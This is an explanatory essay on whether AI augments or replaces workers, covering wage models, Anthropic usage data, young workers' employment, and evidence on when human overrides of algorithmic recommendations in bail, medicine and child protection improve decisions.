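Suppose an investigator checks insurance claims for $80 an hour. Each case takes her ten hours: six to collect documents and write letters, and four to judge whether the claim is genuine. Her firm then gets a machine that costs almost nothing to run. It could use the machine to

- take over four hours of the paperwork,
- take over the four hours of judgement, or
- speed up everything she does, so that she finishes in six hours.

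Labour per case falls from ten hours to six. If the hourly wage stays the same and the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers, the price of a case falls from $800 to $480.

Whether the firm then needs fewer hours of work depends on how many more cases customers order at the lower price. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%. If the firm handled 100 cases a week before, and ε is constant, its total hours become

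1,000 × 0.6^(1−ε)

| Elasticity of demand | Cases per week | Total hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 775 |
| 1 | 167 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 278 | 1,667 |

Total hours stay the same only if the elasticity of demand is one. This calculation assumes that wages are the firm's only cost, which makes the result look better for workers. If wages made up half the original price, the same saving would cut the price by only 20%, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.3 to keep total hours the same.

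Whether the machine augments the investigator or replaces her at some tasks changes none of this, but it may affect her wage. If the machine does the judging, the firm can give the remaining paperwork to a clerk at $30 an hour, and a case costs $180. The investigator then has to accept lower pay or find other work. If the machine does the paperwork instead, the firm still needs someone who can recognise a false claim, just as it does if the machine only makes the investigator faster. A worker who is replaced at a routine task can therefore end up in much the same position as one whose work is augmented.

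Augmentation can also make a skill less scarce. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% more issues per hour, while highly skilled agents did not improve and gave slightly worse answers. If novices can nearly match experienced agents, an employer has less reason to pay extra for experience.

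### From symbiosis to the Turing Trap

The idea that computers should work with people rather than replace them is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that when he tracked his own working hours, he found he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this routine work while people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged the results. He accepted that machines might eventually think better alone, so he thought the partnership might be temporary. The engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), set out to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems.

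Licklider and Engelbart were mainly interested in what people could achieve with computers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson added a concern about who would benefit. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that too many researchers and companies try to build machines that imitate people, the goal that Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence made famous. His argument about bargaining power runs roughly as follows:

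1. A machine that can do a person's work makes that person easier to do without, while a machine that helps with the work makes the person's contribution more valuable.
2. People whose contribution an employer needs can insist on a share of what they help to produce.
3. As machines replace more workers, income shifts from workers to those who own or control the machines.
4. Wealth brings political influence, so workers who have lost their economic power will struggle to win back a share through taxes and laws.
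5. Technologists, executives and policymakers currently have stronger incentives to replace workers than to augment them.

Most people could then end up dependent on those who control the technology, with no means of changing the situation. This is the trap.

A machine can imitate human work without weakening the worker's bargaining power. If one wrote the claims investigator's letters, she would be as hard to replace as before. A tool that helped novices judge claims would weaken her position, even though it would augment their work rather than imitate it. An employer's need for investigators gives any one of them little bargaining power if many others can do the job.

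If machines replaced workers on a large scale, much income could shift from workers to the owners of capital. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a model by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues in which the whole wage bill for a task moves to the owners of capital once AI fully automates it. In their middle scenario, labour's share of US income falls from 60% to 56.1% by 2030. In their extreme scenario, where AI automates about half of all cognitive work, it falls to 45.2%. Wages in cognitive occupations are then 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other work are 33.6% higher. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and the shift from wages to capital is one of the model's assumptions.

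The political step is harder to test. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies, although few of them have work to withhold, so people can keep political power after they stop earning wages. But pensioners are a minority, and a large working population supports them. A country where most people had lost their bargaining power and a few firms earned most of the income might behave quite differently.

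Brynjolfsson's claim about incentives has more direct support. He pointed out that the United States taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital, which gives firms a reason to prefer machines to people even when both cost the same before tax. More recently, according to Business Today's *The AI hiring crisis*, he has said many executives judge AI by how many jobs it cuts because the savings are easy to measure. Better service or a new product is harder to credit to AI.

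He also argued that augmentation creates more value in the long run. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, such as pottery, weaving and cart repair, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the gain in living standards since then has come from new things. The example is a good reason to do more than automate existing work, but it doesn't show that people must do the new work, because a machine that could discover drugs without human help would also produce something new.

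### A model in which AI replaces no tasks

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, modeled how productivity and wages change if AI only augments people. They built two versions of the task model, both without capital (such as the machines a firm owns) and without letting AI take over any task. The models therefore can't represent the shift of income from workers to machine owners that concerns Brynjolfsson, but they can represent how AI affects some workers' pay relative to others'.

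In the first model, using AI takes special expertise, and better technology makes that expertise useful for more tasks. If only a few people have this expertise, they benefit most from an improvement in AI. When more people have it, the same improvement raises productivity more and adds less to wage inequality.

The other model concerns skills unrelated to AI. AI tools change which tasks people can do with their existing skills, and people then choose tasks based on wages. Productivity depends especially on tasks that few people can do, because those tasks delay the rest. Inequality depends more on whether workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

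Suppose a clinic has nine workers who can only take scans and one who can only interpret them. If the clinic's output is the square root of the product of the number of scan-takers and the number of interpreters, it produces √(9 × 1) = 3. A new tool then lets four of the scan-takers interpret scans, and output rises by two-thirds, to √(5 × 5) = 5. If each person earns what their own work adds to output, the pay of each of the nine original scan-takers rises from 0.17 to 0.5. The original interpreter, who was the most skilled worker, has her pay cut by two-thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5, even though no machine replaced anyone.

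In this example, inequality falls as productivity rises. Agrawal and colleagues find that the two can move in the same direction or in opposite directions as AI improves. They think education and training help determine who gains, because the supply of skills affects both inequality and productivity. Their results would matter less if employers mostly used AI to take over tasks. To support their approach, they cite growing evidence that people more often use current AI as a tool.

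### How people use Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index provides some evidence on how often people hand tasks over. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude sort a million chat conversations from one week in November 2025 into five types. It counts two as automation: *directive* conversations, in which a user sets a task and Claude completes it with little discussion, and *feedback loops*, in which the user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed. It counts the other three as augmentation: *learning*, *task iteration* (working on something together) and *validation* (asking for comments on one's own work). In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, Anthropic (2026) compared the results with those of earlier editions:

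| Chat conversations | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

The rest fitted neither category. Anthropic suggests that new features such as memory and file creation may have encouraged collaboration in the autumn, but it still sees a slow trend towards automation over the year.

About three-quarters of the traffic through Claude's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, was classified as automation. Companies often use the interface for routine work such as sorting emails and processing invoices. But Anthropic could analyse this traffic only one request and reply at a time, while a chat conversation can run to many turns. Some of the requests classified as automation may have been steps in a longer collaboration.

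*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, covers a week in February 2026. Augmentation had risen slightly in both chat and the programming interface, and automation had fallen sharply in the programming interface. Claude Code had come to account for a large share of the interface's traffic, and it splits a piece of work into many small requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks. This change in traffic could have changed the percentages even if companies had not started to involve people more.

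In the same data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with Claude and less likely to hand it a whole task. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and 4 points when it also controlled for model, purpose and country. This is some evidence that people learn to use Claude better with practice. However, Claude itself rated whether the conversations succeeded, and people who found it useless had probably stopped using it before six months.

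Experienced users of Claude Code let it do more without asking for their approval. The product seems to affect how much people delegate. In a report with data from spring 2026, Anthropic rated how much freedom people gave Claude from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of work. For a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

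Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to how they used Claude. Those who delegated more were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, though they may already have been enthusiasts. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves. While 10% thought they would likely lose their own job within a year, over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

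### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records suggest that employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

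They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and base pay changed little.

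In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, junior technical positions fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's own hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Economic Index to test whether the kind of AI use matters. They now call augmentation "complementary usage", because in growth theory a labour-augmenting technology multiplies the effective amount of labour. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use. They calculated these differences with the March 2025 edition of the index and again with three later editions combined.

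| Age | Automation, March 2025 | Automation, later editions | Complementary use, March 2025 | Complementary use, later editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | −8.4 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

The link between automation and fewer young workers holds in both versions. Augmentation is associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40, but its estimated effect for the youngest workers is not distinguishable from zero in either version. The evidence linking automation to fewer jobs for young people is therefore much stronger than the evidence linking augmentation to more. However, cuts in junior hiring could partly explain the automation, because all the usage data come from 2025 or later, and firms that had already made such cuts may have turned to Claude to fill the gap.

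Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused. One reason for caution is that exposed occupations employ more graduates. In their main comparison, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the gap halves to 9 points when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. The smaller gap better reflects AI's effect if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, while the larger one does if AI affects graduates because it can do what they learned at university.

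The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true gap behind that second estimate could easily be zero. The two sources give very similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference.

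Critics doubt that AI started the decline. Brookings, a US think tank, calls the evidence inconclusive and cites Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Other researchers blame remote work, which makes it harder for new employees to learn from colleagues. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen slightly less since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points).

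The unemployment figures are weaker evidence than they look. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one do not count towards any occupation. People aged 22 to 25 are also too few to move the average much. The timing is a better objection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for interest rates barely changed their estimate, but their measure of how rates affect each occupation relies on data from before 2020 and may miss the effects on office work.

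AI probably doesn't explain the fall in hiring in 2022, when few employers used it and it could do much less. Interest rates explain the gap just as poorly, because it kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues add further controls, the decline among entry-level workers becomes notable only in 2024, by which time AI was a more plausible cause. AI may well have caused part of the later decline, but we can't tell from these data how much.

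### Augmented in name only

Suppose the claims investigator's machine now prepares the whole case, and she approves its decision in ten minutes, where a case used to take her ten hours. If she approves everything, the firm would reach the same decisions without her, even though she appears to be 60 times as productive. The machine has replaced her at investigating, and she now approves its decisions instead. If approving them takes no skill, she has little bargaining power, whatever her job title.

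The Economic Index can't identify such a case because it classifies how people talk to Claude, not what they contribute. A conversation in which the investigator asked for ten small wording changes could count as augmentation, while a one-line request for a translation would count as automation even if she then spent an hour checking it against the original. A better test would compare her final decisions with the machine's and check whether her changes improved them.

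People can also contribute without checking everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. AI may augment someone who sets useful goals and steps in at the right moments, even if they read little of the output. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge.

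Whether AI augments or replaces people also depends on whose work one counts. Claude augments the work of a manager who goes back and forth with it over each clause of a contract, but her company may no longer need to pay a lawyer to draft it. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of users said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought.

A task can also move from augmentation to replacement over time. In the Economic Index, coding has been shifting from chat, where people often work through a problem with Claude, to the programming interface, where more of the work is automated. An investigator who spends months correcting a machine's drafts may likewise be showing her firm how to do the work without her.

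Even if a worker keeps her job, her firm may stop hiring trainees because the machine does the simple cases they used to learn on. When she retires, the firm may have nobody left who learned the work by doing it, a problem Bainbridge foresaw in automated plants.

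## Whether human overrides improve decisions

A claims investigator who approves a machine's decisions contributes something only if the decisions she changes turn out better than those the machine proposed. A person and a machine have *complementarity* when they decide better together than either does alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this synergy and requires the final decisions to be right more often than both the machine's recommendations and the person's own judgements. If a doctor is right on 80% of scans alone and 85% with software, but the software alone is right on 90%, the two together do better than the doctor but worse than the software.

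### When an override helps

Suppose a reviewer overrides n recommendations on yes-or-no questions, and the machine was wrong in w of those cases. She corrects w decisions and spoils n − w, so the number of right decisions changes by

w − (n − w) = 2w − n

When all mistakes are equally serious, overrides improve decisions only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases people overrode.

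Say a machine errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 80 of its recommendations:

| Machine errors among the 80 overrides | Decisions corrected | Decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (overriding at random) | 8 | 72 | 83.6% |
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 88% |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 92% |

Without any overrides, accuracy would be 90%. The reviewer who catches 30 errors finds them at almost four times the chance rate, but her overrides still lower accuracy. Her task gets harder as the machine improves. If it erred in only 1% of cases, she would have to find errors at 50 times the chance rate just to keep accuracy the same.

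The requirement is also stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because she may replace one wrong answer with another. If she finds the right answer with probability q after rejecting a wrong one, the machine must be wrong in more than 1/(1 + q) of the cases she overrides. This threshold is two-thirds when q is one half.

Mistakes often differ in cost, however. Let a be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, r the cost of rejecting a right one, and p the probability that the machine is wrong in the case at hand. Accepting costs p · a on average and overriding costs (1 − p) · r, so a person should override when

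p > r / (a + r)

If accepting a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a person should override a recommendation when its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, a doctor should override haemorrhage software that clears a scan when she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that it is wrong. When the software flags a bleed, she should override it only if she is at least 90% sure that it is wrong.

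Overrides can therefore help patients while lowering accuracy. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations were to clear a scan, so that the machine's 100 errors were missed bleeds. If an unnecessary follow-up counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed as 9, the errors would cause 900 units of harm without any overrides. The reviewer who catches 30 of them leaves 70 missed bleeds and adds 50 unnecessary follow-ups, for a total of 680 units. She has reduced the harm by about a quarter, although accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88%.

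Real overrides are hard to judge because a person may have spotted an error, or may mind one kind of mistake more than the machine's designers did.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) separates these reasons in a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decide whether a defendant goes free until trial or waits in jail. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

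An algorithm scores each of these risks from 1 to 6, using the defendant's age, criminal record, current charges and similar facts. It recommends detention for anyone with the highest score for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled the 37,855 cases in the data. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

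Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so a simple count of misconduct would have penalised judges for releasing more people. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. If a judge and the algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants but disagree about 20 of them, the judge releases ten whom the algorithm would detain and detains ten whom it would release. She does better than the algorithm only if the ten she releases commit less misconduct than the ten she detains would have.

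But the ten defendants the algorithm would release are in jail, so nobody can see what they would have done. The researchers therefore used the court's rotating shifts, which assign cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how such defendants behave when free. For each score, the researchers plotted defendants' misconduct rates against judges' release rates. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct if the algorithm released everyone up to that score.

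By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although the standard error of that share is 14 percentage points.

The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If the estimate is right, the judges jailed people who were, on average, less risky than those they released. The estimate is uncertain enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges would have been detaining people for no purpose.

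The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and records, so deferring to it more often does not explain their better results. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in this group. No other background characteristic distinguished the better judges from the rest, including experience, gender, race, party and legal training.

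The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers tested this by training a new model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the risk score uses. The predicted decisions of the two groups would have led to almost the same amount of misconduct. The better judges' actual decisions had better results than their predicted ones, while the other judges' actual decisions had worse results. The better judges tended to have a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern, but most judges' departures only added noise.

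In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others said they gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges were also harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they saw a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the rate at which they released other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

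The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. This suggests that the judges weren't simply pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence above all. A judge may also worry about blame, since Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a bail decision for the judge.

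The comparison between better and worse judges is less certain than the overall result. Estimates for individual judges were so noisy that the researchers counted a judge as better if she had more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm. A court would therefore struggle to identify the judges whose overrides it should welcome, even though those who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second. The better judges also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often. If these measures prevent misconduct, some of the judges' advantage came from changing how defendants behaved rather than from predicting it.

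### What experiments on people and AI have found

Bail might be an unusual case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, across many tasks, that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

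The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns with the same design and the same accuracy of AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
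| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The type of task may matter too. When people chose among fixed options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Their combined results were significantly better when people created something, such as a text or an image. But only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from creative tasks, and the average gain in those tasks could be due to chance.

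These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most used systems from before ChatGPT, and few of these could explain their outputs in conversation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

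That second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20. The newer analysis also lags behind current AI, since it includes only peer-reviewed papers. Still, much more capable AI does not seem to have produced complementarity by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This may have other causes, but it fits the idea that each should do what it does best.

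### Who is right when doctors and AI disagree

When the AI is more accurate than the person, combining them might produce worse decisions than using the AI alone. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and over many disagreements the AI is right more than half the time. A person who always sticks to her own answer, or does so in a random selection of disagreements, will therefore be wrong in most of her overrides. To improve decisions, she has to recognise the particular cases in which she is right.

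A person who is more accurate than the machine passes that test even if she chooses at random when to stick to her answer. To do better than she would alone, she has to choose well when to switch to the machine's answer. People seem to do this fairly well. Campagner and colleagues collected seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In all seven, the AI was right in most of the cases where doctors switched to its answer.

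The table is calculated from counts published by Campagner and colleagues. Any final answer that differed from the AI's counts as an override.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides | Share of overrides where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 452 | 45% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 174 | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 1,116 | 37% |
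| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 699 | 48% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 906 | 60% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,623 | 74% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 80 | 69% |

By arithmetic, doctors with AI beat the AI alone exactly where the last column is above 50%. These are also the three tasks on which doctors started out ahead, though the arithmetic doesn't require it, and the 106 experiments showed the same pattern.

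Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts for bleeding risk, where the AI had a ten-point lead, suggest instead that doctors caught most of the AI's errors but turned down too much good advice. Doctors who were right at first kept their answer 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, but those who were wrong at first switched only 37% of the time when the AI was right. Having to commit to an answer first may have made them more attached to it.

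In five of the seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI's answers. The two that used real AI, on spinal fractures and growths in the large bowel, both found complementarity. That is encouraging, but in both studies the doctors were more accurate than the AI.

Other medical evidence is similar. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a 2025 review of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the combination beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The combination worked better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform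 the model alone.

*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports a small test of how physicians handled five cases. They scored 29.0 on average without AI and 33.6 with it, while the AI scored 33.8 on its own. The physicians' involvement therefore added no measurable improvement over the AI alone.

Physicians may well have something to add to a model's advice. In the randomised study in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 gave somewhat better advice than those who could not, but did worse than leading models alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with the model on average and left many of its good suggestions out of their answers. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual answers and the model's.

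The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a related result for written cases. Groups of several people and several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and models made different kinds of error and could compensate for each other. Pooling answers by a fixed rule takes advantage of these differences without requiring anyone to decide whose answer to trust, a decision people often get wrong when one person has the final say.

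### Child-protection workers and what they know

Overrides have worked better in child protection. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some workers could see an algorithm's prediction of risk as they decided. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and also reduced the authorities' surveillance of Black children.

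The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but they did not follow the algorithm mechanically. Notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to information that complemented its prediction. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than the algorithm alone. The injury figures come from a randomised comparison and are strong evidence that the algorithm helped the workers. The evidence that the workers improved on the algorithm is weaker, because it relies on calculating what full automation would have done.

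Screening staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotlines receive about 15,000 calls a year, have a similar tool. It condenses hundreds of facts from government databases, such as criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare, into one score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), staff can look up those records themselves and also know what the caller said, which the score leaves out. If a caller mentions that the child has already moved in with a grandmother, for example, the staff member has a good reason to depart from the score.

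*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research which found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that staff reduced this bias by overriding mistaken scores. Staff did this despite knowing little about how the tool worked, and some made a shared game of guessing its behaviour. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, notes other research suggesting that overrides in child welfare may also improve accuracy, which a smaller racial gap does not prove by itself.

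The bail judges had much less information. They usually decided before the hearing, from a report that contained the risk score, the facts behind it and a few further details. The hearing generally lasted under five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. Extra information probably explains part of the difference between the two settings. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding, that an algorithm's predictions did not improve radiologists' decisions on average unless the radiologists also received information about the patient's context.

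More information does not always help, though. In another study that Angelova and colleagues cite, hiring managers could interview candidates, but those who most often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse recruits. Most of the bail judges also made decisions worse with the little extra information they had.

Some overrides don't appear in such comparisons, because people can change a machine's inputs as well as its outputs. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, most of them in Virginia, where officers calculate a defendant's risk score before a judge sees it. One officer disagreed with the official definition of employment and cared only whether a defendant worked 20 hours a week. If an officer records such a defendant as employed, the recommendation may change from detention to release. A judge who accepts that recommendation appears to agree with the machine,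 although the officer has already overridden it.

### Why a single session can mislead

Most experiments on people and AI last about an hour or less. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis consisted of one session with about 30 cases and no practice. The meta-analysis's results therefore describe people who are new to the system they are using. Someone who uses the same system for a year may learn which of its outputs to doubt, or may stop checking them.

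Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how to separate these effects. The *immediate effect* is the change when a person gets a machine's help for the first time. The *habituation effect* is the difference between someone who has had the help all along and someone who is getting it for the first time. Together they make up the full effect of introducing the machine:

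full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose a doctor reads 89% of scans correctly without the haemorrhage software and 92% when she first uses it. If she then grows complacent and slips to 87%, the immediate effect is +3 points and the habituation effect is −5, so the full effect is −2. If she instead learns when to doubt the software and reaches 95%, the full effect is +6. A single-session experiment would measure +3 in both cases.

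A longer trial can also mismeasure the benefit of a machine's advice. Researchers often show the advice on a random selection of each person's cases and compare those cases with the rest. But a doctor who has come to rely on the software may read the remaining scans less well than she used to. Suppose she was right on 89% of scans before she ever used the software, and is now right on 91% with it and 85% without it. The trial would show a gain of 6 percentage points, although her accuracy has risen by only 2 since she started using the software.

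Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results when people become complacent, tire of constant alerts, or gradually learn whom to trust. Giving the software to some doctors for the whole study and withholding it from the others avoids this problem, but measures only the overall effect. A hospital that saw no benefit could not tell whether the software was useless from the start or doctors had stopped paying attention to it.

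One proposed trial has four kinds of participant. Some people always have the machine's help, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Comparing new starters with people who have never had help gives the immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new starters gives the habituation effect. Comparing people who have just lost the help with those who never had it shows whether using the machine has eroded their own skill, which the colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway also tried to find out. Dividing participants this way makes each group smaller, so the estimates are less precise. The method also assumes that the machine stays the same throughout the trial, but current AI often changes.

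Few researchers have addressed the problem. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 took account of changes in people's behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients.

Berger and colleagues think the short experiments make combinations of people and AI look worse than they could be, since participants had little chance to learn. The evidence on complacency suggests that long use could also make these combinations worse. Researchers have measured overrides in real work over several years for only a few groups. One is the bail judges, whose city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s. Judges with more years on the job were no better at overriding the algorithm. The judges had little opportunity to learn from their decisions, because a defendant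 arrested again while on release usually came before a different judge.

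## What makes a person responsible for accepting or rejecting a recommendation

Whether a judge is responsible for a crime by a defendant she released depends on what she could have done, what she knew, and what we mean by "responsible". Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but that alone doesn't make them to blame for every such crime, and a judge who followed the algorithm's recommendation can still be to blame.

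Suppose the haemorrhage software clears a scan, the doctor accepts the result, and the patient dies from a bleed that both missed. The doctor might be responsible in any of four senses:

- She helped to cause the death if the patient would have lived had she rejected the result.
- She held a role that made reading the scan her job.
- She is morally blameworthy if she should have acted differently and has no good excuse.
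- She is legally liable if the law makes her pay for the harm or lets a court punish her.

A person can be responsible in one sense without being responsible in the others. If a bleed was too faint for any doctor to see, the doctor who missed it helped to cause the patient's death but is not to blame for it. The head of radiology is responsible for the department's scans even if he was on holiday that week. The hospital may owe the family compensation although nobody did anything wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple kind of causal control, while criminal law usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

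### Control and knowledge

A person usually deserves moral blame only if they had control over what happened and knew enough about it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. One of his examples is a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm hides the ground, so if the vehicle falls into a hole, we would not hold the technician responsible.

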